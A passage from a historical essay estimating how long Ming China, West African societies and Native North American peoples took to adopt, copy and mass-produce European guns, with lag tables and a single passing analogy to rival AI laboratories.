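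| Event | Cannon | Lag | Handguns | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | 1378–1386 | 0 | About 1396–1442 | 0 |
| First use | 1386–1423, probably 1394–1402 | 0–45 years | About 1396–1450 | 0–54 years |
| First local copy | By 1453 | Up to 75 years | No date | Unknown |
| Wide use | 1440–1453 | 54–75 years | 1450–1514 | 8–118 years |
| Mass production | 1453–1526 | 67–148 years | By 1593 | Up to 197 years |

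The firmest dates are 1514 for wide use of handguns and 1522–1526 for mass production of cannon. These are the latest possible dates, so the true lags may be considerably shorter.

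## How long did Ming China take to adopt foreign guns when it already made its own?

The Chinese invented the gun, and the Ming dynasty (1368–1644) was making guns by the thousand long before a European ship reached its coast. The Ming was therefore an experienced producer catching up with better foreign designs, which is closer to the position of a rival AI laboratory than Japan's was. Ming officials had copies of a Portuguese breech-loading cannon within about six years of seeing it. They ordered 10,000 arquebuses in 1558, ten years after the first good evidence of Ming soldiers using them. They took 15 to 19 years to copy the long, heavy cannon of the seventeenth century.

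### A country that already had guns

By the twelfth century, Chinese soldiers were fighting with fire lances, tubes of gunpowder tied to spears. Metal guns followed in the thirteenth century, and a bronze one from Xanadu, the Mongol summer capital, carries a date equivalent to 1298.

The early Ming army used guns on a scale that no European state could match. *The Japanese landing on Busan*, an article on the military history website Weapons and Warfare, says that almost 10% of the army's 1.2–1.8 million soldiers had guns before the end of the fourteenth century, and that the capital's arsenals made 3,000 cannon and 3,000 handguns a year from 1380 to 1488. Tonio Andrade's *The Gunpowder Age* (2016), a major recent history of guns in China, gives the same quantities for every three years, which agrees with the dynasty's own regulations. Even 1,000 handguns a year is ten times what counts here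 as mass production, but at that rate the capital would have needed 120 years to arm 120,000 men. Either provincial workshops made many more guns, or the 10% was a quota that the army did not always fill.

Andrade argues that China fell behind between about 1450 and 1550. European guns became longer and more accurate in this period, while Chinese handguns remained short tubes on poles, without locks. He thinks this happened because the Ming fought fewer large wars in that century than European states did, and because Chinese city walls were so thick, with cores of packed earth, that founders had little reason to develop wall-breaking cannon. When the Portuguese arrived, Ming officials could see that Portuguese guns were better than their own.

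### The Portuguese breech-loader

The first import was a light cannon on a swivel mount. Gunners put powder and shot into a separate metal chamber, shaped like a beer mug, and wedged it into the open rear of the barrel. They could fire quickly if they had several chambers loaded in advance. The Chinese called the gun *folangji*, from their word for the "Franks", or Europeans.

Gu Yingxiang, an official in Guangzhou, saw the guns when a Portuguese embassy arrived there in 1517. He later described an iron gun with a large belly, a long neck and five small chambers that its crew loaded in turn. An interpreter gave him one and a recipe for the powder. Gu tested it on a drill ground and found it reached only about a hundred paces. He thought it excellent on ships and acceptable on walls, but useless in the field.

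The gun may have reached China earlier. Weapons and Warfare's *Sengoku Jidai* reports evidence of a *folangji* in the coastal province of Fujian in 1510, a year before the Portuguese took Malacca. Asian traders could have brought such guns before the Portuguese did, or a later writer could have used a familiar name for some other weapon. Better evidence shows that knowledge of the design had spread beyond Guangzhou by 1519. That year Lin Jun, a retired official in Fujian, had a tin model of the gun made. He sent it with a powder recipe to the philosopher and general Wang Yangming, who was putting down a prince's revolt, but it arrived after the fighting had ended.

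The Ming began copying Portuguese guns with the help of Chinese defectors. He Ru, a local police inspector who had collected duties on Portuguese ships, knew of Chinese men on board who had lived among the Portuguese for years and could cast guns and make powder. The regional commander, Wang Hong, sent agents to approach them while pretending to sell wine and rice. The men came ashore one night and made guns to the Portuguese pattern. According to a Ming account written about fifty years later, Wang used these copies to drive off the Portuguese in 1521–1522 and captured more than twenty of their guns. The account flatters Wang and may exaggerate what the copies did, but the Ming certainly captured guns, and *folangji* were at the imperial court by 1522.

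The large batches come from the *Collected Statutes of the Great Ming*, an official handbook that appeared in 1587. It records the following production:

| Year | Batch | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1523 | 32 large bronze guns of about 180 kg, each with four chambers | Trials on the frontiers |
| 1528 | 4,000 small guns | Defence of forts and walled towns |
| 1529 | 300 more small guns | Not stated |

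The official *History of Ming*, completed two centuries later, says instead that the Ming first made these guns in 1529, on Wang Hong's advice. Andrade also dates Wang's proposal to 1529, while Weapons and Warfare has 1530. The handbook is closer in time to the events and far more specific, and the court had moved He Ru to Nanjing in 1524 to supervise production there. Wang was probably asking for wider use of a gun the arsenals already made, and the later historians mistook his proposal for the start of production.

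Noordam (2021), in *Military innovation and intrastate warfare*, agrees that Chinese users took up Portuguese cannon immediately and enthusiastically. The gun, which the Chinese called the *folangji*, was fairly easy to copy because Chinese founders had been casting bronze guns for more than two centuries and it could work even if its parts fitted imperfectly. Hot gas escaped at the joint between chamber and barrel, which reduced the gun's power somewhat, but European originals had the same fault.

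### The arquebus arrives twice

Ottoman-style matchlocks reached China's far north-west through the oasis of Turfan during fighting between 1513 and 1524. Few Chinese soldiers adopted them, and there is no sign that China began making them on a large scale as a result. Portuguese crews probably brought arquebuses to the south coast in the same years.

The second arrival, in the south-east in the 1540s, had a much greater effect. Chinese, Japanese and Portuguese smugglers and pirates operated there, and some had matchlocks. A Ming soldier named Li Guangshou wounded a smuggler with one in 1548. The same year, Ming forces destroyed the smugglers' port of Shuangyu, on an island off Zhejiang province.

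Great Ming Military (2014), an enthusiast's blog, says that the attackers captured several Portuguese gunsmiths and forced them to teach Chinese smiths, after which Chinese matchlocks, previously poor, improved. A coastal defence manual of 1562 describes the captives only as foreigners "skilled with guns", which could mean good shots or gunsmiths. It says that Ma Xian then made the weapons and Li Huai the powder, and that the results were finer than the originals. Qi Jiguang, a general who fought the pirates, wrote that China got the weapon from the Japanese. Because the crews were so mixed, both the Portuguese and Japanese origins may be correct.

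The arquebus was harder to copy than the *folangji*. China's large gun industry helped, but most of its experience was in casting. A good arquebus needed a long, thin barrel of forged iron, with a straight bore and the sealed rear end that Japanese smiths had struggled to make.

The Ming court then ordered 10,000 arquebuses in 1558. Great Ming Military states that an arsenal in the capital manufactured them that year, while Andrade says only that the government ordered them. The *Collected Statutes* has a brief entry under that year saying that the guns were made, but an official handbook might use the same wording for a quota. Ten thousand guns equalled about ten years of the capital's handgun production under the older rules, so the arsenals may have expanded or taken several years to fill the order. Either way, production of at least 100 a year by 1558 seems likely.

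According to the blog, Wang Zhi, who had probably accompanied the first Portuguese gunmen to Japan, was forced to make matchlocks for the court after his arrest in 1557. But Chinese gunmaking had begun years before his arrest, so he can't have been its source.

### How Qi Jiguang drilled his gunners

Qi Jiguang needed men who could beat pirates at close quarters. From 1559 he recruited peasants and miners from Zhejiang, and in 1560 he described their training in a manual, the *Jixiao xinshu* ("New Treatise on Military Efficiency"). His main worry about the arquebus was that if every man fired at once, the enemy could reach the line before anyone had reloaded.

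Qi therefore made the gunners fire in turns. They held their fire until the enemy came within about a hundred paces. Each platoon sent one team of gunners to the front when a bamboo flute sounded. Nobody could fire until the team's leader had fired. Each trumpet blast then signaled one round of fire, and the gunners fired their remaining shots together only if the trumpet sounded continuously. Soldiers with shields, spears and long branching bamboo poles fought beside them and protected them while they reloaded.

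Ming soldiers had already fired in turns in 1388, when the general Mu Ying arranged men with guns and fire arrows in three lines against an enemy with war elephants. So Qi could fit a foreign gun into an existing tactic. His manual appeared 45 years before the Janissaries' volley drill of 1605.

In 1568 the court moved Qi to the northern frontier, where the enemy was Mongol cavalry. He built brigades around wagons that soldiers could draw up as a wall. His manual of 1571 gives each brigade 128 heavy wagons, with two *folangji* and four arquebusiers per wagon, or 256 cannon and 512 arquebuses in all. A brigade with that many guns easily meets the standard for wide use. However, these are the numbers Qi wanted, so we can't tell from the manual how many guns his brigades actually had.

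### Why a large order proves so little

Northern soldiers disliked the arquebus. Qi complained that they clung to their "fast lances", a simpler type of firearm on a pole, even after practice-ground trials in which the arquebus hit the target ten times as often as the fast lance and five times as often as the bow. He blamed their stupidity and impatience, but they had at least one reasonable objection. Great Ming Military's *Weatherproofed arquebuses of the Ming Dynasty* (2015) describes complaints that the strong northern wind blew the priming powder out of the pan. Zhao Shizhen, a firearms specialist of the 1590s, designed two arquebuses to reduce the problem. He was still trying to win over the north some forty years after the great order, which suggests that the arquebus had not spread evenly through the army.

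The order also doesn't show how good the guns were. An arsenal could meet a quota with badly bored barrels, and a soldier who had seen a barrel burst would have had good reason to prefer his old weapon. Some guns may also have stayed in storehouses. Even 10,000 good arquebuses would have armed less than 1% of an army as large as the early Ming army was on paper.

The war in Korea gives a better idea of what Ming troops used. In 1593, they relied heavily on cannon to retake Pyongyang from a Japanese army that had many more arquebuses. An army slow to adopt one foreign gun could still win with others. Because they had so much artillery, the Ming needed the arquebus less than the Japanese did.

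### The red barbarian cannon

The third import was a long muzzle-loading cannon. The surviving type is about 2 metres long, weighs 1.8 tonnes and has a bore of 12 cm. It was much more powerful than a *folangji* because no gas escaped at the breech. The Chinese called it *hongyipao*, "red barbarian cannon", after their name for the Dutch, whose ships appeared off the coast in 1601 and 1604.

This starting date is debatable. Noordam lists a muzzle-loading cannon, the *falcão*, among the Portuguese designs that the Chinese adopted in the early sixteenth century, so the red barbarian cannon was a bigger and better version of a kind of gun that Chinese founders had already encountered. Counting from the *falcão* would add about eighty years to each lag. Counting from the Dutch ships seems fairer, since Ming officials were trying to get the heavier gun.

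Ming officials tried copying and buying European guns at almost the same time. Around 1619–1620, the official Huang Kezuan brought smiths from Fujian to Beijing, where they cast 28 large bronze guns on a pattern from Luzon, in the Spanish Philippines, where many Fujianese worked and traded. Meanwhile, Xu Guangqi, a senior official and Christian convert, arranged to buy cannon from the Portuguese at Macao. Other guns came from European ships wrecked on the south coast.

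Eleven of the imported cannon were on the walls of Ningyuan in 1626, when Nurhaci, the Manchu ruler, attacked the city. The defenders drove him off, giving him the first serious defeat of his career. Some of Huang's copies had gone to the frontier before 1621, and the Manchus soon captured several, but Ningyuan is the first well-documented success with the new gun.

The Ming lacked, among other things, the skill to aim. European gunners used instruments and tables to relate a cannon's angle to its range, and they knew how thick the metal should be at each point along the barrel. Capturing a gun did not give the Ming this knowledge, so Portuguese instructors from Macao trained Ming gunners at Dengzhou, a port in Shandong. In 1632 mutineers took the city and, according to the *History of Ming*, seized more than 20 red barbarian cannon and about 300 other Western guns. Their leaders went over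 to the Manchus the following year, with cannon and trained crews.

By then the Manchus were casting their own red barbarian cannon. They made the first in 1631, five years after their defeat at Ningyuan, using captured Chinese craftsmen. The Ming had needed 15 to 19 years to reach the same point, but the Manchus could take men who already knew how to make the guns. Weapons and Warfare's *Sengoku Jidai*, in a post on the fall of the Ming, credits Hong Taiji, Nurhaci's son, with a broad programme to make firearms and train specialist troops to use them.

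Evidence for mass production is weak. According to the same post, the court asked Adam Schall, a German Jesuit in Beijing, to make smaller and lighter guns. He reluctantly made 20 prototypes, and 500 guns followed the next year. The order dates from the dynasty's last years, since Schall produced a book on gunnery at about the same time, in 1643. Five hundred guns would meet the threshold of 100 a year, but light guns are poor evidence that the Ming mass-produced a 1.8-tonne cannon. The stock at Dengzhou suggests earlier large-scale production, though an unknown share of that stock was imported.

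The quality of Chinese guns is easier to establish. By about 1642, Chinese gunmakers were casting bronze barrels around an iron core, which combined the advantages of both metals. This technique depended on China's long experience of casting iron.

### Did China keep pace until the eighteenth century?

Andrade calls the years from about 1550 to 1700 an age of parity. In his account, Chinese armies adopted European guns quickly, improved some of them and drilled their gunners as well as anyone. They also defeated European forces. In 1661–1662 the Ming loyalist Zheng Chenggong, known in the West as Koxinga, took Taiwan from the Dutch. In the 1680s the Qing, the Manchu dynasty that had replaced the Ming, drove the Russians from the fort of Albazin on the Amur River.

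Andrade concedes that Europeans had two advantages. Their large warships could beat Chinese fleets in deep water, and their low, angled fortresses were very hard to storm. Zheng had big cannon but still needed nine months to take the main Dutch fort.

On this view, the gap reopened because China fought too few serious wars. After the Qing destroyed the Dzungars, their last great steppe rival, in the 1750s, they faced no enemy strong enough to force them to improve. European states kept fighting one another and also began to study gunnery scientifically. In 1742 the English mathematician Benjamin Robins published a method for measuring a bullet's speed by firing it into a heavy pendulum. When Britain attacked China in 1839, British guns were far better than Chinese ones.

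The battles with Europeans are weak evidence of parity because the European forces were so small. Zheng landed about 25,000 men against a Dutch garrison of fewer than 2,000. His victory proves that he could win a war on his own coast, but we can't infer from it how his army would have done against a European one of equal size. The speed of copying is better evidence for Andrade. Even so, the Ming relied on defectors, captives and hired instructors throughout, and parity may be too strong a word for an army that had to keep importing its designs.

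The later eighteenth century was not very peaceful either. The Qing fought in Burma in the 1760s, in the mountains of western Sichuan in the 1770s, and in Vietnam and Nepal after that. During the Sichuan war they sent for a Portuguese Jesuit, Félix da Rocha, to help with their artillery. Andrade's explanation still holds if the quality of the enemy's guns is what matters, since none of these opponents threatened the dynasty with better ones.

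The economic historian Philip Hoffman points to older causes in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015). He argues that European rulers taxed heavily and fought similar rivals almost continuously, while China's main enemies were often nomads, against whom early guns were less useful. Andrade replies that Ming armies used guns against nomads from the start. This suggests that guns were of some use on the steppe, but a different enemy could still have pushed China to improve them faster.

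### The Ming lags

The ranges, and "wide use" for the two cannon, mean the same as in the Ottoman table. The *folangji* times are counted from 1517 and would be seven years longer if the 1510 report is correct. The arquebus range is wide almost entirely because of the unsuccessful first arrival through Turfan.

| Event | *Folangji* | Arquebus | Red barbarian cannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | 1517 | 1513–1548 | 1601–1604 |
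| First use | 1521–1522 (4–5 years) | 1548 (0–35 years) | 1626 (22–25 years) |
| First local copy | 1521–1523 (4–6 years) | About 1548 (0–35 years) | 1619–1620 (15–19 years) |
| Wide use | 1528–1571 (11–54 years) | 1560–1571 in Qi's armies (12–58 years); later in the north | 1626–1632 (22–31 years) |
| Mass production | 1528 (11 years) | 1558 (10–45 years) | 1632–1643, low confidence (28–42 years) |

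## How long did West African societies take to adopt guns, and why did they rarely mass-produce them?

Armies on the Gold Coast, in what is now Ghana, came to depend on guns around the 1690s, more than two centuries after Portuguese ships first reached the coast. The kingdom of Benin took longer, and most armies of the inland savannah went without guns until the nineteenth century. Nearly all the guns came from abroad. Historians know of no West African workshop that produced complete guns in quantity before about 1890, when smiths working for Samori Touré, a ruler at war with France, were copying French rifles.

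### Early contact, late adoption

Portuguese sailors reached West Africa south of the Sahara in the 1440s and, by 1472, the coast of Benin, a kingdom in what is now southern Nigeria. Roese and Smith (1999), in *Cannon Known from the Former Kingdom of Benin (West Africa)*, date the first recorded European visit to Benin's capital to 1485 or 1486. The king wanted guns, and in 1513 or 1514 his men seized a cannon from a Portuguese ship. Soon afterwards, his ambassador in Portugal asked for firearms. According to local tradition, a cannon with a European crew helped Benin drive off an invading army in about 1515–1517.

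Kea (1971), however, argues in *Firearms and warfare on the Gold and Slave Coasts* that historians have overestimated the role of guns in Benin's sixteenth-century wars. Portuguese arquebusiers accompanied the kingdom's armies, but its own troops had no guns. In 1603, while besieging a rebel town near Lagos, the king had to ask a Dutch ship's crew to break down the gate with their two cannon. Around 1700, a Dutch visitor reported that people hunted with guns but thought little of them, and that few knew how to handle them.

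Guns also came from the north. The earliest mention of firearms around Lake Chad concerns Idris Alooma, who ruled the Muslim state of Bornu in the later sixteenth century. *Firearms in the Central Sudan* (Fisher, 1971) quotes a chronicler who praised God for giving Alooma Turkish musketeers and many household slaves "who became skilled in firing muskets". In 1591 a Moroccan army crossed the Sahara and used muskets and light cannon to defeat Songhay, the strongest empire of the western savannah. Even so, according to Reid's *Warfare in early modern Africa, c. 1450–c. 1850*, horsemen with lances remained the main force in the savannah for another two hundred years or more.

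West Africans adopted guns much faster on the Gold Coast and the neighbouring Slave Coast, which runs east to western Nigeria, once Dutch merchants began selling them in large numbers in the mid-seventeenth century. *The gun-slave hypothesis and the 18th century British slave trade* (Whatley, 2017) summarises the research on what followed. The flintlock was replacing the matchlock by the 1680s and changing how armies fought by the 1690s. In 1701 the new Asante state won its independence from its neighbour Denkyira, partly by getting guns and cutting off Denkyira's supply. By 1730, according to the historian Robin Law, the kingdom of Dahomey dominated the Slave Coast with a large standing army of gunmen. Over the eighteenth century the bow almost disappeared from some coastal areas.

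Access to guns depended on distance from the sea and on who controlled the roads. Asante forbade the sale of arms to the north. In 1794 guns were still rare in Futa Jallon, a highland state in modern Guinea, although its leaders were eager to buy them. The neighbouring Susu had better access to the coast, and almost all their soldiers carried guns.

### Why the coast waited two centuries

The Catholic Church forbade the sale of firearms to non-Christians. King Manuel of Portugal applied this rule in 1514, when he wrote to the king of Benin that he would gladly supply arms and cannon once Benin had embraced Christianity. In 1522 the pilot of a Portuguese ship trading nearby had orders to keep Africans from getting the weapons on board. The ban was not fully enforced, since another ship listed a barrel of gunpowder among its merchandise in 1535. The kingdom of Kongo, in Central Africa, offers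 a rough test of how much the ban mattered, because its king accepted baptism in 1491. Kongo's armies did acquire muskets, sometimes with Portuguese musketeers to help them. Yet Reid finds that guns had a limited effect all along the Atlantic coast in the sixteenth century, and that soldiers used them alongside bows. Permission to buy guns was therefore not enough to make adoption rapid.

Another explanation is that early guns were not very useful in West Africa. Damp heat rusted the barrels, and powder and burning cord were of little use in the rainy season. Thornton's *Warfare in Atlantic Africa, 1500-1800* (1999), as Whatley summarises it, adds that the great advantage of bullets in Europe was that they pierced armour, which soldiers seldom wore in and around the African rainforest. Bullets could still go through undergrowth and through shields that stopped arrows.

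The matchlock was probably not the main cause of slow adoption, because the Dutch were already selling guns in large numbers before the flintlock replaced it. Damp also affected later guns. *Firearms in the East African Hinterland* (Pawełczak, 2025) describes nineteenth-century muskets corroding on the other side of the continent, and an explosion that killed 40 people who were trying to dry wet powder. As late as 1870 the explorer Richard Burton advised travellers to the tropics to take a flintlock that they could convert into a matchlock.

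The increase in the number of sellers best fits the dates of adoption. A ban on gun sales could hold while one Catholic kingdom, Portugal, dominated the trade. The Protestant Dutch did not observe the ban, the English followed them, and the Portuguese then began selling guns too, for fear of losing business. Competition probably also lowered prices, but there is little evidence for this. A Dutch agent in Benin's port valued his flintlocks at 16 pounds of ivory each at the end of the seventeenth century, but there is no comparable price from a century earlier.

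The number of sellers doesn't explain every delay in adopting guns. People in Benin could buy Dutch guns by 1700 but made little use of them. In the savannah, cavalry armies already fought effectively against their neighbours, and slow-loading guns were awkward to use on horseback.

### How many guns did Europeans sell?

The English Royal African Company shipped 2,615 firearms a year to Africa between 1680 and 1685. A century later, Europe as a whole was shipping hundreds of thousands a year. In a 1977 article, Inikori estimated that West Africa imported between 283,000 and 394,000 guns a year in the second half of the eighteenth century, excluding the coast around the mouth of the Congo, which took about 50,000 more. The historians David Eltis and Lawrence Jennings later estimated lower imports, rising from 20,000 a year in the 1680s to 200,000 in the 1780s.

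The estimates differ partly because nobody has a full count. British customs officers did not list guns separately for most of the century, although Inikori found figures for the value of gun shipments between 1796 and 1805. He estimated that Britain shipped 150,000–200,000 guns a year and that Europe as a whole shipped about twice as many. His total therefore depends on Britain's share of the trade, and an error in that share would change it by tens of thousands of guns. The estimates also cover different periods, since Eltis and Jennings's figure is for a single decade that began with Britain, France and the Netherlands at war. Even by the lower estimate, West Africa was importing far more guns than any reasonable threshold for wide use would require.

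Import figures do not show how many men had working guns. Manufacturers made cheap "trade guns" specially for Africa, and many must have broken or rusted within a few years, though some historians think the guns' reputation for poor quality is exaggerated. People also used guns for hunting, guarding caravans and firing salutes at funerals.

### Did the guns produce the captives who paid for them?

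European merchants mainly wanted enslaved people in return for guns. Inikori found that those who sold captives had a much stronger preference for guns than those who sold ivory or food. In a 1730 report quoted in W. A. Richards's 1980 study of the gun trade, the head of the Dutch post at Elmina, on the Gold Coast, wrote that imported guns had caused "terrible wars" whose prisoners Europeans then bought. If he was right, adoption could lead to more adoption, because a state without guns was in danger from neighbours who had them, and captives were the easiest thing to sell for guns.

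A correlation alone cannot settle the matter. Thornton argued that African rulers may have bought more guns simply because they were building larger armies for reasons of their own. Whatley therefore tested whether gunpowder came first. He used gunpowder because, unlike guns, it appears in the British customs records every year and doesn't last long in the tropics. For each year from 1699 to 1807 he compared the gunpowder that Britain sent to Africa, the total value of the goods that British ships exchanged for captives, and the number of captives they bought. His model first estimates the usual long-run relationship between these three quantities. It then asks what happened after a year in which gunpowder was above its usual level. In simplified form:

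growth in captives this year = α × last year's surplus of gunpowder + effects of earlier changes

If guns helped people to take captives, α should be positive. The basic model gives 0.12, but chance alone would produce a result that strong about one time in five. Some captives taken with British powder went to French or Portuguese ships, so Whatley gave more weight to years in which British traders dominated the ports they used. The estimate rose to 0.15, a result that chance alone would produce about one time in twenty. By that estimate, a 10% surplus of gunpowder led to about 1.5% more captives the next year. The link also ran the other way, with gunpowder shipments growing for another two or three years after sales of captives rose.

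Whatley repeated the test with 17 other kinds of goods in place of gunpowder. Most showed no clear effect, but four did: wrought iron, glass, miscellaneous manufactures and one class of textiles. Customs officers may have counted guns as wrought iron, which would explain that result. The other three have no obvious use in capturing people, so their effects suggest that some of the gunpowder result reflects a general expansion of trade.

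A further test used the periods after wars, when British powder mills had spare capacity and sold powder cheaply to Africa. It gave a slightly larger effect, 0.18–0.19. But peace also made sailing safer for slave ships, so the number of captives could have risen in those years without extra powder.

Whatley also writes that a 1% increase in gunpowder raised slave exports by 50% over five years. He almost certainly means 0.5%, because his model uses logarithms and his other five-year estimates are 0.36 and 0.40. That effect is still important in a trade that took millions of people. Guns probably increased the number of captives, but the evidence doesn't show how many wars they caused.

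### What local smiths could make

West African blacksmiths were skilled ironworkers and commonly repaired guns, but Whatley found no evidence that anyone in the region manufactured firearms in the eighteenth century. Some people made gunpowder, including a low-quality kind that the Scottish traveller Mungo Park saw in the western Sahel in 1796. In the nineteenth century, powder makers in the savannah mixed seven parts saltpetre with two of charcoal and one of sulphur, which is close to the European recipe. They got the saltpetre and charcoal locally but had to import the sulphur.

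Benin came nearest to making a whole gun of the older kind. James Fawckner, an English sea captain who visited in 1825, heard from people he trusted that local smiths could make every part of a musket very well except the lock. He also saw European cannon that he thought might be models for the smiths. Around 1787, envoys from a distant inland kingdom made a larger claim, telling a French trader through an interpreter that their country had cannon foundries and made every kind of weapon in his fort. Nobody has confirmed this, and the envoys also said that ships came to their king by another sea, so they may not have been from West Africa.

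The flintlock's lock was an obstacle to local production because its springs and striking parts had to be hard, well fitted and reliable, but the import figures suggest that the ready supply of foreign guns mattered more. A Japanese lord of the 1540s could not import guns by the thousand, so he had good reason to pay a smith to learn to make them. Two centuries later, a merchant on the Gold Coast could get guns from several competing nations. Fawckner noted that mining iron in Benin was expensive, and a smith who spent weeks on one musket would have struggled to sell it for less than a Birmingham gun. Even then, his customers would still have wanted imported powder, as Native North American gun owners did.

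### Samori Touré's rifles

Samori Touré built a large state in what is now Guinea and its neighbours, and resisted French conquest until 1898. His infantry began with muskets from the coast. French troops had breech-loading rifles with ready-made cartridges, so a soldier could fire much faster and lie down while reloading. *Firearms, Horses and Samorian army Organization 1870–1898* (Legassick, 1966) says Samori replaced his muskets with breech-loaders and repeating rifles between mid-1891 and mid-1892, buying them from traders in Freetown, the British port in Sierra Leone. *Technological Resistance* (Harvey, 2020) dates the start of the change to 1885. Both dates may be right, because a French visitor in 1887 found only a handful of modern rifles among Samori's picked guards.

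By 1892 Samori also had a gun industry. Harvey describes more than 400 blacksmiths who repaired old weapons, combined parts from broken guns, and copied the French Gras rifle. Samori sent gunsmiths to learn at the French armoury in Saint-Louis, in Senegal. The French army adopted the Gras in 1874, and Samori's forces first met the French in 1881, so his smiths copied it at most about eleven years after they could first have seen one. Witnesses disagree about whether the smiths copied the plain Gras or the Kropatschek, a version with a magazine. Much of the testimony comes from French officers, who had some reason to make their enemy sound formidable.

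Samori needed local production more than earlier rulers had. The Brussels Act of 1890, an agreement among the colonial powers, restricted African buyers in much of the continent to flintlocks and common powder. Smugglers still supplied him, but the French advance was cutting his routes to the coast. He also relied on imported cartridges, most of them from Spandau in Germany. When the French captured one of his stores, they found 70,000 cartridges and 80,000 cartridge cases, which his men may have intended to refill.

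Whether this amounted to mass production depends on one poor source. An article from Sea Lion Press, a publisher of alternate-history fiction, puts output at about twelve guns a week. That would be roughly 600 a year, well above the threshold of 100, and 400 smiths could plausibly have made that many. But the figure may include guns rebuilt from old parts. Production ended with Samori's capture in 1898, within about a decade of starting.

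### The West African lags

For older guns, the lag to mass production is known only as a minimum, because colonial conquest ended West African states' chance to build such an industry. On the Gold and Slave Coasts, the count of years stops in 1800, the end of the century for which Whatley found no local manufacture. In Benin, it stops in 1897, when British troops took the capital. Bornu is left out because its first recorded guns were already in use, so there is no date of first contact to count from.

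The long lags to wide use on the Gold and Slave Coasts start from the arrival of the first Portuguese ships. Starting from the flintlock's spread in the 1680s would reduce them to about 10 to 50 years. Samori's lags start from his first possible contact with French breech-loaders.

| Event | Gold and Slave Coasts | Benin | Samori's breech-loaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | By 1472 | 1485–1486 | 1881–1885 |
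| First use | 16th century, low confidence (about 30–130 years) | 1600–1756 by its own people (about 115–270 years) | 1887–1892 (2–11 years) |
| First local copy | None known by 1800 (at least 328 years) | All but the lock by 1825 (at least 339 years) | By 1892 (up to 11 years) |
| Wide use | 1690–1730 (about 220–260 years) | About 1775–1800, low confidence (about 290–315 years) | 1891–1892 (6–11 years) |
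| Mass production | None known by 1800 (at least 328 years) | None known by 1897 (at least 411 years) | 1892–1898 if the output figure is right, low confidence (7–17 years) |

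## How long did Native North American societies take to adopt guns without making them?

The Haudenosaunee, a league of five nations in what is now upstate New York, had hundreds of gunmen by the 1640s. That was 30 to 40 years after they first faced a gun, but only about ten years after they found people willing to sell them guns in quantity. The Chickasaws of northern Mississippi took at most 16 years from the first traders' visit. Historians know of no Native people in North America who produced complete guns or gunpowder in quantity.

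*Thundersticks* (Silverman, 2016), a history of guns in Native America, finds the same pattern across the continent for more than two centuries. One people got guns early and raided its neighbours, who then had to arm themselves, and the early buyer's advantage shrank.

### The Haudenosaunee and their Dutch suppliers

The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, were the Mohawks, Oneidas, Onondagas, Cayugas and Senecas. The Mohawks first encountered guns in 1609, in a battle where Quebec's founder Samuel de Champlain and a few French musketeers fought alongside the Mohawks' Algonquin, Innu and Wendat enemies. The Mohawks' wooden armour could stop arrows but not bullets.

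For the next quarter-century, the Mohawks had almost no way to buy guns. The French were so few that they avoided arming even their allies, and hostile peoples blocked the way to the English at Jamestown, as DuVal (2024) explains in *Indigenous Agency*. Dutch ships began trading on the Hudson River in the 1610s. When Dutch travellers visited Mohawk towns in the winter of 1634–35, the Mohawks kept asking them to fire their guns. First Second Books, which published a comic-book version of the travellers' journal, says the visit took place before the Mohawks had guns of their own.

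The *Journal of New Netherland*, a Dutch chronicle of 1641–1646, reports that the Mohawks got a few guns from the English for as many as twenty beaver pelts each. Settlers near Fort Orange, the Dutch post at modern Albany, saw the profit and sold the Mohawks more, and traders from Holland then brought guns in "great quantities". A musket cost the Dutch about 12 guilders, while twenty pelts could fetch 120 guilders in Europe.

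According to the chronicle, 400 Mohawks had guns. Smallpox had recently reduced the Mohawks from an estimated 7,700 people to 2,800. If a quarter of the survivors were men of fighting age, more than half of them would have had guns. The 400 is a round number that nobody can check, but even 200 would have been a large force for such a small nation.

### The war on the Wendat and the end of the advantage

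The Wendat, whom the French called Hurons, were a large confederacy near Lake Huron. From the late 1630s, Haudenosaunee bands of 10 to 50 men ambushed Wendat and Algonquin canoes on the Ottawa and St Lawrence rivers. They fired a volley or two and then attacked with hatchets and clubs. French Jesuits living with the Wendat thought the attackers had about twice as many guns as their victims. On Jesuit advice, the Wendat rebuilt some forts with straight walls and corner towers, so a few gunmen could cover every side.

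In 1648 and 1649, Haudenosaunee armies of up to 1,000 men overran the Wendat towns and killed or captured thousands of people. According to a Jesuit account, the 1649 army carried mostly firearms. The Haudenosaunee then broke up the neighbouring Petuns and Neutrals, and from 1653 attacked the Eries, who had no guns.

By 1663 the enemies of the Haudenosaunee were catching up. That year the Susquehannocks, who lived to the south, drove off a Seneca attack. In December, Sokoki gunmen held a fort in what is now New Hampshire and inflicted a hundred or more casualties. The Haudenosaunee's large advantage in guns had therefore lasted a little over twenty years. DuVal writes that they still had about twice as many guns per warrior late in the century. This is compatible with Silverman's account, because defenders behind a palisade could inflict unacceptable losses even with fewer guns than the attackers.

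### Virginia, New England and Mississippi

The Powhatans of Virginia met English guns in 1607. Within two years, German workmen who had fled Jamestown smuggled eight muskets to the Powhatans. Fausz (1979), in *Fighting "Fire" With Firearms*, dates the Powhatans' first killings of colonists with muskets to 1618. The clearest evidence of Powhatans using guns in battle is from September 1622, when they ambushed soldiers with English guns. Colonists complained the next year that the Powhatans shot as well as Englishmen or better, but nobody counted their guns.

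In southern New England, Governor William Bradford of Plymouth complained in 1628 that Native people had killed colonists with European guns. The Pequots of Connecticut had bought some guns from the Dutch and French, and used them against the English in the Pequot War of 1636–1637. Two girls they held captive for two weeks saw at least 16 guns. That is very few for a nation with up to 1,000 fighting men, and Naumec (2023), in *Arms and Armor of the Pequot War*, concludes that the bow was still the Pequots' main weapon in open battle.

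The region had far more guns by King Philip's War of 1675–1676, when Metacom, a Wampanoag leader whom the English called King Philip, fought them with a coalition of peoples. The *Battle of Great Falls Technical Report* (2025), an archaeological and historical study, cites two counts. In August 1675, about 30 of the 40 men with Metacom had guns. In December, a Narragansett fort held 400 guns for about 800 men. The second count is probably a better guide to the region, because Metacom's 40 men were left from a force of 250, and men with guns may have been more likely to stay.

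Guns moved inland through Native traders, often decades ahead of European settlers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *When Native Americans were arms dealers* (2016). At first, the peoples who raided the Chickasaws also kept them from reaching the gun sellers. English traders from Carolina reached them in 1686 and were visiting regularly by the mid-1690s. In 1702, the French commander Pierre Le Moyne d'Iberville estimated that 700 to 800 of their 2,000 fighting men had guns. The Chickasaws paid largely in captives, many of them from the neighbouring Choctaws. One organiser of the raids recalled giving them 300 muskets for a promise of only 15 slaves.

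### Why Native buyers wanted flintlocks

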